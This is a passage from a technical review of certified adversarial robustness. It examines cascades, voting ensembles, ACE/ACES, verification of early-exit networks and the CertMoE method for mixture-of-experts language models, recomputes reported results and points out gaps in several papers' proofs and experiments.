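| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 straight-line | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

The first row is the source of the abstract's best-known claim, that accuracy fell to 11% against a claimed 97%, although the table lists the claimed figure as 96.33%. These results may understate the problem. On one digit cascade, an attack that used the real verifiers cut accuracy to 4.93%, compared with 7.67% for the attack that used the scores, but it took about 70 times as long.

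Mangal and colleagues say that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. This is true of seven of the eight digit cascades, but of none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their best single networks, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, so they have no valid certified accuracy. The attack didn't cover the cascade behind the 63.6% figure, because the public files contained only one of its networks. The theorem still invalidates the proof behind that figure, though nobody has measured how many of the cascade's certificates are false.

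The program that Mangal and colleagues attacked also differs slightly from the original. When no network has a certificate, their version returns the last network's label, whereas the original returns no label. Some of their counterexamples may rely on this fallback, so the original might have returned no label instead of a wrong one. The theorem does not rely on the fallback, since the cascade's answer at x′ is also certified.

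### Which certificates can be combined?

Certificates can be combined freely if they all describe the same function. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a cascade of verifiers rather than networks, in which a verifier that needs more compute runs only if a faster one fails. This is sound because both verifiers check the same network, so either proof is enough. In one experiment, the cascade raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%, because each verifier could certify some inputs that the other could not.

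*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) goes further by combining verifiers within a single certificate. For each wrong label, it tries verifiers in order of increasing compute until one proves that the label can't win. One verifier may rule out "cat" and another "truck". The results form a valid certificate once they rule out every wrong label, again because they all concern the same network.

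To combine different networks soundly, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. Each network has a fixed share of the votes, and the label with the most votes wins. The vote has a certificate if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

Networks with a certificate can't change their answers anywhere in the ball. In the worst case, every other network switches to the same rival, but the winner still has more votes if the inequality holds. If three equally weighted networks vote and two have certificates for A, the vote is certified, because two thirds is more than one third. In the earlier example of two equally weighted networks, the input 0.59 gets no certificate, because network 2's certified half of the vote is not more than network 1's uncertified half.

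Voting can raise certified accuracy in principle. Mangal and colleagues imagine three networks that each certify 50 of 100 images, with exactly two certifying each of the first 75. The vote then certifies 75 images, which is the maximum because there are 150 certificates and each image needs two.

In their experiments, however, voting never beat the best single network. The networks in a cascade are especially unsuitable for voting because each one specializes in images that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so their certificates rarely overlap. With equal votes, the six networks in the first row of the table certified 0.01% of the digits, compared with 95.54% for the best of them alone. When the researchers let a program choose the weights, it usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one network. In those cases the other networks couldn't affect the result, so an engineer could delete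 them.

Three networks trained independently on all the images had the opposite problem of being too similar. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best single network certified 46.43% of images, compared with 43.48% for an equal vote and 42.35% for a vote with learned weights. Mangal and colleagues left open how to train networks with the right amount of overlap.

The way the attack works suggests another sound rule, which is to certify the cascade at x if all its networks give x the same label y. If one of them has a certificate at a nearby x′, its ball around x′ includes x, so it must give both inputs the label y. The original cascade can therefore return only y or no label anywhere in the ball around x. But this rule would certify few inputs for these networks. An equal vote of the same six networks was right on 61.68% of digits, so all six can't have agreed on the right label more often than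 that.

Another option is to blend the networks' outputs, which avoids a gate and its jumps but requires running both networks on every input. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) averages the predicted probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one, and proves that the mixture inherits the robust network's guarantee under certain assumptions. For example, suppose the robust network has 80% of the weight, and its probability for the right label exceeds that for any other label by at least 0.3 throughout the ball. In the accurate network, another label can lead by at most 1, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The right label's lead in the mixture is then at least 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so the mixture has a certificate even though nobody has verified the accurate network.

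### Certifying the choice as well

Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, keep the gate and certify it. Their design, ACE, has three parts: a selector S, a small network C that a verifier can handle, and a large, accurate network K (the "core"). For each input the selector outputs 1 or 0, and the whole network computes

N(x) = S(x) · C(x) + (1 − S(x)) · K(x)

An answer from the small network has a certificate if the verifier proves two things about the ball:

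- the selector outputs 1 everywhere in it;
- the small network gives the same label everywhere in it.

The first condition is route stability, the step missing from the cascade. It is feasible here because the selector is an ordinary computation that a verifier can bound, and its output doesn't depend on whether a proof succeeds. If either condition fails, or if the input goes to the core, ACE still returns an answer but without a certificate. The published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, tries to certify the core by default, but its instructions recommend turning this off because the core is usually too large and has not had certified training.

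The selector can be a separate network that predicts whether an input will be easy to certify. To save training time, the code can copy the small network's weights into the selector and retrain only the last layer. Alternatively, the selector can use the entropy of the small network's output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the labels. If the entropy is low enough, the system keeps the small network's answer. This is close to an early exit based on confidence, except that the next stage is a separate network.

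Mueller and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, ACE has an ordinary accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5%, so 62.6% of the test images get a correct answer with no guarantee. That ordinary accuracy was unusually high at the time for a network with any certificates, but single networks have since reached much higher certified accuracy. The 2026 verification competition's network for this radius has 6.6 points less ordinary accuracy than ACE but 38.5 points more certified accuracy, which would make it a better choice for most safety purposes.

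Better training hasn't removed the trade-off that ACE was designed to manage. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares two recent training methods under the same conditions. One had 1.69 points higher ordinary accuracy on average, but 3.52 points lower certified accuracy.

### The same design with smoothing

Deterministic verifiers limit the size of ACE's small network. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids this limit with a variant called ACES, which replaces both the selector and the small network with smoothed versions that vote over noisy copies of the input. The core still runs once, on the plain input.

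The selector's vote gives a radius within which its choice can't change, and the small network's vote gives a radius within which its label can't change. The certified radius is the smaller of the two. Suppose the noise has strength 0.5, the selector picks the small network for 98% of the noisy copies, and the small network gives 90% of the copies the same label. The two radii are then 1.03 and 0.64, so the certified radius is 0.64. If the selector picked the small network for only 80% of the copies, the certified radius would fall to 0.42, even if the labels were more consistent. The method allows each vote a 0.05% chance of error, to keep the total at 0.1%.

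If the selector's vote clearly favours the core, ACES returns the core's answer with a radius of zero. If the vote is too close to decide, ACES returns a label only when the core and the small network agree, and otherwise returns no answer.

Horváth and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs, using entropy to make the choice. Raising the entropy limit sends more images to the small network. The radius is a straight-line distance of 1.0:

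| Entropy limit | Ordinary accuracy | Small network provably chosen | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 47.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

The row for 0.1 is the most attractive because it gains 28.2 points of certified accuracy and loses only 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy. The selector also chooses well, since the small network can certify a correct label for 89% of the images provably sent to it, compared with 42.2% of all images. At this limit, the selector clearly chooses the small network for 45.0% of images, but this choice can be proved to hold out to radius 1.0 for only 31.8%.

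A distance of 1.0 is small for a photograph. In a 224 × 224 pixel image with colour values from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly would alter each value by less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

### What these designs save in computation

These ensembles were designed for accuracy and robustness, and most of them increase computation. A cascade has to run a verifier before returning even an ordinary prediction, and may have to do this for every network in the chain. A voting ensemble runs all its networks on every input.

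ACES needs far more computation than its core alone because it uses 100,000 noisy copies of each image, both to certify and to predict. On one graphics card, the 500 ImageNet photographs took 23.8 hours, or nearly three minutes each, although this includes trying more than 100 entropy limits. Horváth and colleagues describe the extra computation for a larger core as negligible, but it is negligible only compared with the smoothing.

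Later work has reduced the computation needed for smoothed ensembles, which combine their members' outputs and take one vote over noisy copies of the input. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses one network with five output heads instead of five separate networks. In some settings this gave better certified results than an ensemble of up to ten networks, but certification still used 100,000 noisy copies. *CEAR* (2026) instead gives more weight to the outputs of members that remain reliable under heavy noise. This preserved some certificates at large radii, but it still runs every member.

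Only the original ACE could plausibly save computation. Let s, c and k be the costs of running the selector, the small network and the core, and let q be the share of inputs that go to the small network. The average cost per input is

s + q · c + (1 − q) · k

This is less compute than always running the core if q · (k − c) > s. If the selector and the small network each use 1 unit of compute, the core uses 10 and q is 30%, the average is 1 + 0.3 + 7 = 8.3 units, 17% less than always running the core. With entropy selection, the small network is also the selector, so the average falls to 1 + 7 = 8 units.

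These figures cover only predictions, but a user must also run the verifier to know whether a particular prediction is certified. Interval bounds, which ACE's code uses for networks trained with them, need about two multiplications per weight, compared with one for a prediction. Applying them to the selector and the small network whenever the small network's prediction is used would add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the first average, giving 9.5. That still saves 5%, but the tighter bounds that the code uses for other networks take more computation and could easily cancel the saving.

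## How is an early-exit network verified, and what did the experiments find?

In an early-exit network, the later layers continue from the same values the exit used, whereas in ACE an input sent to the core starts again from the beginning. Elboher and colleagues published the first verification method for early-exit networks in December 2025. They proved robustness several times faster for networks with exits than for the same networks without them. Part of that speedup comes from proving something different, and some of the paper's robustness figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

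### The property

Let w be the label that the network gives to x₀, from whichever exit. At an early exit, a label wins if its confidence is above the threshold T. At the last layer, the label with the highest score wins. A counterexample is an input in the ball for which some exit k and some rival label i meet two conditions:

- i wins at exit k;
- w has not won at any exit before k.

The second condition is the gate condition, which keeps out spurious counterexamples.

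Here w is the network's own answer, which may be wrong. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, SAFE means that it classifies every input in the ball as a dog. The property also allows inputs to leave at different exits, so a certificate does not limit how much computation an input in the ball can trigger.

### One exit and one label at a time

The basic algorithm goes through the exits in order and checks every rival label at each one. For each pair, it queries the verifier for an input that meets both conditions. It returns UNSAFE at the first counterexample, or SAFE if it finds none. With E early exits and C labels, Elboher and colleagues count E(C − 1) + 1 queries, since a single query covers all the rivals at the last layer. Two early exits and ten labels therefore take 19 queries.

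The network is robust exactly when none of the queries has a solution. If an input in the ball gets a wrong label i, it gets that label at some exit k, and w can't have won before k, or the input would already have left. That input therefore solves the query for k and i. Conversely, any input that solves this query leaves either at k with label i or earlier with a label other than w, so the network is not robust. There are finitely many queries, so the algorithm always finishes with the right answer if the underlying verifier does.

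### Two shortcuts

Most of those queries are unnecessary when the network is confident. The improved algorithm adds two cheaper questions at each early exit. With T = 0.9 they are:

1. Does w's confidence exceed 0.9 for every input in the ball? If so, nothing gets past this exit, and the algorithm can stop and return SAFE.
2. Does w's confidence stay at 0.1 or above for every input in the ball? If so, the other labels share at most 0.9 between them, so no rival can exceed 0.9, and the algorithm can skip the nine rivals at this exit.

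Stopping is safe only because the algorithm has already ruled out rivals at the earlier exits. Elboher and colleagues' encoding of the first question also has a small gap. They search for an input whose confidence in w is strictly below 0.9, so they miss any input at exactly 0.9, which would also continue. Replacing "<" with "≤" closes this gap, as it does the similar one in their basic formula.

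The one-number network from earlier illustrates both shortcuts. Its exit has confidence x + 0.35 in A, and A's final margin is 0.58 − x. For inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, the exit's confidence in A falls as low as 0.75, so the algorithm can't stop there, but it can skip checking the rival class, B, at that exit. At the last layer, it must run the full check for any input that both gets that far and is classified as B. No such input exists, so the answer is SAFE.

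If the centre moves to 0.575 and the radius shrinks to 0.02, the lowest confidence in A is 0.905, so the first question completes the verification in one query and the verifier doesn't check the last layer. That layer would classify x = 0.59 as B, but no input in this ball reaches it.

### What route stability buys

Both algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the whole network. Elboher and colleagues prove a better limit for balls with stable routes. If every input in the ball leaves at the same exit as x₀, and no layer before it has more than k neurons, the improved algorithm takes time at most

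2^(k · d) × (a polynomial in the number of neurons)

where d is the number of layers up to that exit. The exponent for the full network would use all the layers. With ten ReLU neurons per layer and six layers, the worst case is 2⁶⁰ on/off patterns, about a billion billion. If everything leaves after the second layer, it is 2²⁰, about a million.

The algorithm works without prior knowledge that the route is stable. At each exit before the one x₀ uses, w fails the threshold at x₀, so the algorithm moves on. At the exit x₀ uses, the algorithm stops with SAFE if w passes throughout the ball, or with UNSAFE if some rival wins there.

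The proof fixes each ReLU as on or off and then solves a set of linear constraints, which takes polynomial time. This step is weak because a softmax threshold is not a linear constraint, so the step works as written only if the gate compares logits, the raw scores before softmax. Elboher and colleagues describe their threshold as one on the logits in their discussion of related work, but their exits end in a softmax, and the second shortcut works only if the confidences add up to one.

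### Replacing softmax with comparisons of scores

The limits on score leads given earlier, ln 81 and ln 9, follow from a form of softmax that contains only differences between scores. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, build their analysis on it. Let mⱼ be w's lead over rival j. The confidence in w is then

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ))

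with one term in the sum for each rival. The confidence exceeds 0.9 exactly when the sum is below 1/9. With ten labels there are nine terms. If every lead is above ln 81 ≈ 4.39, each term is below 1/81, so the sum is below 9/81 = 1/9 and w wins. In the other direction, all the terms are positive, so if the sum is below 1/9, each single term must be too. Every lead must then be above ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

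The same algebra covers the other two questions that the algorithm asks. For ten labels and T = 0.9:

| To prove over the whole ball | This is enough | This is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| w always exceeds 0.9 | w leads every rival by more than 4.39 | w leads every rival by more than 2.20 |
| w never falls below 0.1 | no rival overtakes w | no rival leads w by more than 2.20 |
| rival i never exceeds 0.9 | i never leads w by more than 2.20 | i never leads all other labels by more than 4.39 |

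In the second row, ordinary robustness of the exit's top label is enough to skip the rivals when there are ten labels, because the top label among ten always has a confidence of at least 0.1. With 100 labels, w would need a lead of ln 11 ≈ 2.40 over every rival, and the 4.39 in the first row would rise to ln 891 ≈ 6.79.

When the smallest lead is between 2.20 and 4.39, it does not determine whether the input exits. If w leads one rival by 3 and the other eight by 6, its confidence is 0.93 and the input exits. If it leads all nine by 3, its confidence is 0.69 and the input continues. To settle many such cases without analysing softmax, a verifier can find the lowest value of each lead separately and put those nine values into the formula for p. This gives a valid lower bound on the confidence, but the bound is loose when the nine lowest values come from different inputs. It is one of the basic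 bounds listed by Wei and colleagues, whose main contribution is a set of curved bounds that follow softmax more closely than the straight lines of earlier work.

They also remark that formal reasoning about softmax outputs has had little attention, because most verification looks only at which raw score is highest. Elboher and colleagues found that their method fails in tools without proper softmax support. Such a tool could still give correct SAFE answers by using the comparisons above, but it would also give some extra UNKNOWN answers.

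### Did the experiments meet the theorem's conditions?

The guarantee of completeness requires a complete verifier, and the verifier used in the experiments, α,β-CROWN, was not complete for networks with softmax exits. Its branch and bound is exact for ReLU because a ReLU neuron is linear on each side of the split. MathWorks, which offers the verifier in MATLAB, describes the β-CROWN algorithm as complete for networks whose only nonlinearity comes from piecewise linear activations, but a softmax exit adds another nonlinearity.

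For curved functions, the verifier uses the method from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The method splits a neuron's range at the point that makes the bounds on both sides as tight as possible, which it looks up in a precomputed table. On one network with sine activations, this raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. But each piece of a curve is still curved, so splitting tightens the bounds without making them exact, and the method stops at a time limit. Verification can also be incomplete for pure ReLU networks. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that a verifier can try every split and still fail to finish, unless its bounding step also checks whether any input can produce a given combination of splits.

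The printed algorithm can return SAFE even when the verifier hasn't settled a query. In its checks on rivals, it reacts only to UNSAFE and otherwise moves on. The second shortcut has the same flaw, since it skips the rivals unless the verifier finds an input with confidence below 0.1. The pseudocode is correct under the theorem's assumption, but α,β-CROWN can also answer UNKNOWN. A safe implementation must run the rival checks unless the verifier has proved that it can skip them, and must return SAFE only if the verifier has proved everything that the answer relies on. The experiments report UNKNOWN results, so the program that Elboher and colleagues ran presumably works this way, but their paper doesn't link to code that would confirm it.

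The workaround for joined conditions checks each part separately. If each check covers the whole ball, the program can certify a ball only when w wins throughout it at some exit and no rival wins anywhere in it at any earlier exit. This condition is somewhat broader than route stability, because it allows some inputs to leave early with the right label, but it is narrower than the property the paper defines. It would leave the first trace above, from 0.4 to 0.6, undecided.

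### The networks and the radii

Elboher and colleagues first trained each network normally, without exits. They then froze it, attached one small classifier per exit and trained these classifiers one at a time. The finished network's last layer therefore gives exactly the same output as the original network.

| Network | Images | Parameters | Exits after | Accuracy without exits | Accuracy with exits | Leave at first exit |
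|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-6 | MNIST digits | 1.5 million | layers 1, 2 and 3 | 98.18% | 98.20% | 98% |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 million | convolutions 1 and 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | blocks 1 and 2 | 86.43% | 86.11% | 67% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 million | convolutions 6 and 10 | 93.45% | 93.14% | 83% |

The exits lower accuracy by a third of a point at most, and most test images never reach the later layers.

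The researchers used 100 images per network and five radii (0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001), and allowed 30 minutes per example. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart, so no other 8-bit image lies within 0.001 of a stored photograph. A certificate at that radius still covers slight preprocessing errors, but an attacker who has to supply an ordinary image file cannot make a change that small.

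### How much the shortcuts saved

The times below are averages per query:

| Network | SAFE, basic | SAFE, shortcuts | UNSAFE, basic | UNSAFE, shortcuts | UNKNOWN, basic | UNKNOWN, shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-6 | 13.0 s | 1.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 672 | 652 |
| LeNet-5 | 56.9 s | 7.3 s | 2.3 s | 2.3 s | 253 | 256 |
| ResNet-18 | 409.4 s | 42.6 s | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | 159 | 162 |
| VGG-16 | none proved | 1,532 s | 5.4 s | 8.8 s | 68 | 53 |

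SAFE proofs became about 8 to 11 times as fast on the three smaller networks. On VGG-16, the basic algorithm proved nothing within the time limit, while the improved one succeeded in some cases, taking about 26 minutes on average. UNSAFE answers took slightly longer because the shortcut checks don't help when a counterexample exists.

Most of the speedup comes from making fewer queries. For FC-6, which has three exits, the basic algorithm makes 3 × 9 + 1 = 28 queries, at about 0.47 seconds each. With the shortcuts, the median SAFE proof took 0.40 seconds, about the time of a single query. For ResNet-18, the basic algorithm makes 19 queries at about 22 seconds each, and the median with the shortcuts was 19 seconds. So the first query at the first exit typically succeeded, and the algorithm stopped there. The basic algorithm is a weak baseline because it checks every rival class at every exit,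 even when the first exit has already settled the result.

Proofs were faster, but they did not yield many more certificates. The number of UNKNOWNs fell by 22% on VGG-16 but by only 3% on FC-6, and it rose by three results on both LeNet-5 and ResNet-18.

The UNKNOWN counts also don't match the described experiment. One hundred images at five radii make 500 queries, yet the table lists 652 UNKNOWN results for FC-6. Elboher and colleagues mention adding intermediate radii between those that are quick to prove and those that are quick to refute, so the table may cover more than the five radii they list. They don't give the query totals, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. The paper has only one version, dated 23 December 2025, so there is no later version that explains or corrects the counts.

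### Does adding exits make a network easier to verify?

Elboher and colleagues suggest adding exits to an ordinary network to make it easier to verify. On ResNet-18, this cut the total time for SAFE queries from 1.55 hours to 0.37 on an Apple M3 computer, and from 1.31 hours to 0.28 on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The reduction came from the hard queries, while easy ones took about as long as before. The total time for UNSAFE queries rose from 2.3 minutes to 3.5, a small increase compared with the time saved.

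The most striking result came from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 labels. The researchers tested 25 images at each of three radii. At 0.1, every answer was UNSAFE, with or without exits. At 0.01, the verifier refuted 20 cases with exits and 21 without, and settled none of the rest. It certified images only at 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, where it proved 14 of the 25 cases with exits in about an hour and none without exits in two hours.

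These certificates do not cover the original network. In the small example with centre 0.575, one query at the exit proves that the network with exits outputs A throughout the ball. Without the exit, the input 0.59 gets label B, so the original network is not robust in that ball. A proof at an early exit transfers to the original network only if the last layer is also proved to output w throughout the ball, which is the slow computation that the exit made unnecessary.

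Adding exits creates a different network that is easier to verify than the original, so an engineer who wants the faster proof must deploy the exits as well. This may be worthwhile, since the exits also save computation and lose little accuracy.

Elboher and colleagues also compared the exit each image uses in ordinary operation with the exit at which the proof finished. Of the 39 SAFE cases on ResNet-18 whose image left at the first exit, the verifier finished 37 there too. They take this as support for the assumption of stable routes, but it shows that stability is common only among the balls the verifier certified. Balls with unstable routes are harder to certify, especially with the workaround for joined conditions, so they would more often be UNKNOWN and therefore excluded from this comparison.

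For LeNet-5, all the counterexamples were at the first exit. No gate precedes that exit, so the workaround changes nothing there and these counterexamples are genuine. This could be because the shallow first classifier is the easiest to fool, or because the program has trouble confirming counterexamples at later exits, where it needs the joined conditions.

### Thresholds and the position of the exit

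Raising the threshold on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, at radius 0.005, made the network more accurate and more robust, but slower to run and verify. The score comparisons suggest that it became more robust because an attacker who wants to fool an exit must get a rival ahead of w by more than 2.20 at T = 0.9, and by more than ln 99 ≈ 4.60 at T = 0.99. The higher threshold also makes it harder for w to meet the threshold throughout the ball, so the verifier has to go deeper into the network more often.

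Softmax never reaches 1, so at a threshold of T = 1 the network never exits early and behaves like the original. By the paper's measure, the network was most robust at this setting but also took the longest to verify, so exits made this network less robust but easier to certify.

That measure is

SAFE / (SAFE + UNSAFE)

which leaves out every case the verifier failed to settle. Counterexamples usually turn up within seconds, while proofs can take many minutes, so the missing cases probably include many robust ones. This lowers the score of any network that is slow to verify. The network without exits came first despite that handicap, which makes the finding more believable.

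The experiment on exit position has the opposite problem. It compared two versions of ResNet-18 with a single exit each:

| Exit | Accuracy | Time per image | SAFE | UNSAFE | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 87.57% | 30.6 ms | 121 | 109 | 190 |
| After block 2 | 89.21% | 36.9 ms | 85 | 108 | 227 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the earlier exit makes the network more robust. Their measure gives 53% for the exit after block 1 and 44% for the exit after block 2. But the verifier refuted robustness for almost the same number of balls, 109 and 108 out of 420. The earlier exit scores higher because it has 36 more SAFE answers and 37 fewer UNKNOWNs. Because each UNKNOWN ball may or may not be robust, the true shares of robust balls lie in ranges that overlap almost completely, 29% to 74% for the earlier exit and 20% to 74% for the later one.

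The table shows that the earlier exit made robustness easier to prove, but it includes only one network of each kind. Both are more accurate than the ResNet-18 without exits in the main experiments, so the researchers must have trained them separately, and some of the difference could come from training.

### The comparison with certified training

In an appendix, Elboher and colleagues compare early exits with certified training, using figures from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024). Mao, Balauca and Vechev retrained the leading certified training methods under equal conditions and tuned them more carefully than their inventors had. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the best method reached 78.82% ordinary accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy. Elboher and colleagues report 71.34% accuracy and 60.61% robustness for an early-exit network, and conclude that their fine-tuning preserves robustness.

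The two robustness figures measure different things. The early-exit result is for a radius of 0.005, while the result from Mao and colleagues is for 2/255, about 0.0078, which is more than 50% larger. Mao and colleagues report the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified. Elboher and colleagues report SAFE answers as a share of settled cases, which exclude UNKNOWN answers. If 45% of the cases were UNKNOWN, as they were for the ResNet with its exit after block 1, then 60.61% of the settled cases would be about 33% of all cases. Unless Elboher and colleagues first removed the images that the network mislabels, some of the SAFE answers are for wrong labels, which certified accuracy excludes.

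Certified training also leaves far fewer images undecided. For the benchmark's best network, strong attacks failed on 67.69% of images, so the true share of correct and robust answers is between 64.41% and 67.69%. For each of the benchmark's networks with adversarial training but no certified training, Mao and colleagues tried to certify the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none.

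Elboher and colleagues rightly say that an engineer could use certified training and early exits in the same network. Certified training keeps the bounds tight, and exits shorten the part of the network that the verifier has to bound. They did not test the combination. It seems a more promising experiment than the comparison, because every network they tested was trained in the standard way, and that alone could explain many of the UNKNOWNs.

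### Other properties and later work

Another appendix extends the method from robustness to other properties. At each exit, the verifier would look for an input that breaks the new property there and for which label w has not passed the threshold at an earlier exit. As written, this does not work for every property, because the condition ignores the other labels. That is harmless for robustness, since an early exit with another label is already a violation. But if the property is a limit on a controller's output, for example, an input may be allowed to exit early with another label. The query could then report a violation at a later exit that the input never reaches. The condition has to be that no label has passed the threshold at an earlier exit.

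Verifying fairness requires a bigger change. Elboher and colleagues propose comparing two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, but their formula compares both at the same exit. The network may produce one person's output at the first exit and the other's at the last. A verifier would therefore have to check every pair of exits (nine pairs for a network with two early exits and a final one), with the gate conditions for both people.

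The joined conditions, at least, should no longer be an obstacle, because the version of α,β-CROWN in the May 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts them. Elboher and colleagues had expected such support to simplify their encoding. Reusing work between queries could also help, since the method runs many similar queries on one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* presents a method that saves the neuron combinations it has ruled out, which would suit this task. If no input in a ball can produce a combination, no input in a smaller ball around the same image can either, so a verifier could work from the largest radius down and keep the combinations it has ruled out.

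Research on early exits themselves has focused on questions other than verification. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) has a theorem about correct exits at a limited depth, but it covers training samples, not the balls around them. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) confirms that most methods still use confidence thresholds, the kind of gate that the verification method assumes. It also argues that making those confidences more accurate is not enough, and that exits should take account of whether the prediction is likely to be right and how much more computation continuing would require. If designers build gates on such a score, a verifier will have to bound that score over the ball too, and the shortcut at 0.1 will fail unless the scores still add up to one.

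## Can networks that pick experts, channels or tokens for each input be certified?

Existing methods can certify a network that picks its parts for each input, provided they treat the network as a black box and certify a vote over its outputs. It is less clear whether a method gains anything by examining which parts the network picks. CertMoE, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the first to try this for mixture-of-experts language models. Attacks break far fewer of its certificates than of the ones it is meant to replace. However, its proof has gaps, and the failures that motivated it probably have causes other than routing.

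### How CertMoE works

CertMoE certifies the label that a language model gives to a text when an attacker may replace up to d words. It has five steps:

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random 20% of the words masked. For each copy and each layer, it counts how many tokens use each expert and lists the K most used, where K is the number of experts the model runs per token. The share of copies in which expert e makes this list is that expert's score, q.
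2. It calls the K experts with the highest scores the smoothed route. The Z highest form a larger pool, where Z is a chosen fraction ρ of all the experts in the layer.
3. It tries to prove that replacing d words can't bring an expert from outside the pool into the smoothed route.
4. It blocks every expert outside the pools, lets the router choose among the rest, and takes a vote over newly masked copies. This restricted model is the "sub-network". The method then tries to prove that d changed words can't overturn the vote.
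5. It takes the smallest d that any layer's routing proof or the voting proof allows. If three layers allow 2, 1 and 3 words and the vote allows 2, the certificate covers one word.

The proof in step 3 succeeds if

lowest q on the smoothed route − highest q outside the pool > 2βΔ

Δ is the chance that a random mask leaves at least one changed word visible, and β is the chance that an expert is on the list in those copies. Changing the words can move each score by at most βΔ. The factor of two has the same source as in the margin rule for compressed networks. The vote in step 4 has the same kind of condition, with a constant γ in place of β.

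These scores and votes come from samples, so each proof has some chance of error. If each of L layers has an error chance of α and the vote has one of δ, the total is at most Lα + δ by a union bound. Wang and colleagues allow 5% for all the layers together and 5% for the vote, so a certificate should be wrong at most 10% of the time.

The pool is larger than the route because experts overlap in what they do, so the router may switch a text between similar experts without changing the answer.

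### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 100 film reviews from SST-2, which are either positive or negative, and 100 news items from AGNews, which fall into four topics. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 layers and runs 4 of 60 experts per token, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 27 layers and runs 6 of 64 (plus two that always run), and Phi-3.5-MoE has 32 layers and runs 2 of 16.

The main baseline is RanMASK, from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. It masks random words and takes a vote, with no special treatment of routing. After each method issued its certificates, three attack programs tried to change the vote, using no more word changes than the certificate covered. A violation is a certificate that at least one attack broke:

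| Texts | Model | Certified by RanMASK | Violated | Certified with CertMoE | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Qwen | 94 | 33% | 64 | 6% |
| SST-2 | DeepSeek | 89 | 39% | 44 | 9% |
| SST-2 | Phi | 94 | 36% | 38 | 0% |
| AGNews | Qwen | 89 | 10% | 78 | 6% |
| AGNews | DeepSeek | 72 | 30% | 31 | 6% |
| AGNews | Phi | 89 | 8% | 27 | 0% |

CertMoE also reduced violations for a second baseline, SelfDenoise, in which a language model fills in the masked words before the vote, but the gain was less consistent. With Qwen on AGNews, the violation rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.3%. CertMoE takes about twice as long as RanMASK because it smooths the routing as well as the answer.

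### Why did the ordinary certificates fail?

Smoothing certificates are usually "black-box", as *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes, so a correct one holds whatever route each input takes through the network. If attacks break a third of the certificates, the calculation, the sampling or the test must be wrong. Wang and colleagues instead blame changes of route.

The calculation is the first suspect. Let p be the share of masked copies that vote for the winning label. Zeng and colleagues prove that changing d words lowers this share by at most βΔ, where β is now the chance that a copy votes for the winner, given that at least one of the words to be changed is visible. The text gets a certificate if

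p − βΔ > 0.5

The proof is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the method uses p instead of computing the worst-case β.

Zeng and colleagues justify this with an experiment. They choose the changed positions at random, estimate β for each choice, and find that the average is almost identical to p. But the average would match p for any classifier, because every mask leaves the same number of words visible and so is equally likely to overlap a random set of positions. Keeping only the overlapping masks therefore removes, on average, the same proportion of votes for each label, which makes the average β exactly p. The experiment can't show that β is close to p for the words an attacker would choose.

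The answer depends on those words. Suppose each copy of a ten-word review has six words masked, so that any given word is visible in 40% of the copies. The model labels every copy that shows one decisive word "positive", along with 75% of the other copies. The overall positive share is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. Estimating β as 0.85 gives a loss of 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, which leaves 0.51, so the review gets a certificate. But the true β for that word is 1. An attacker who replaces it could change the label of every copy that shows it, which would reduce the positive share to 0.45 and make the majority label "negative".

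### Light masking cannot certify a single word

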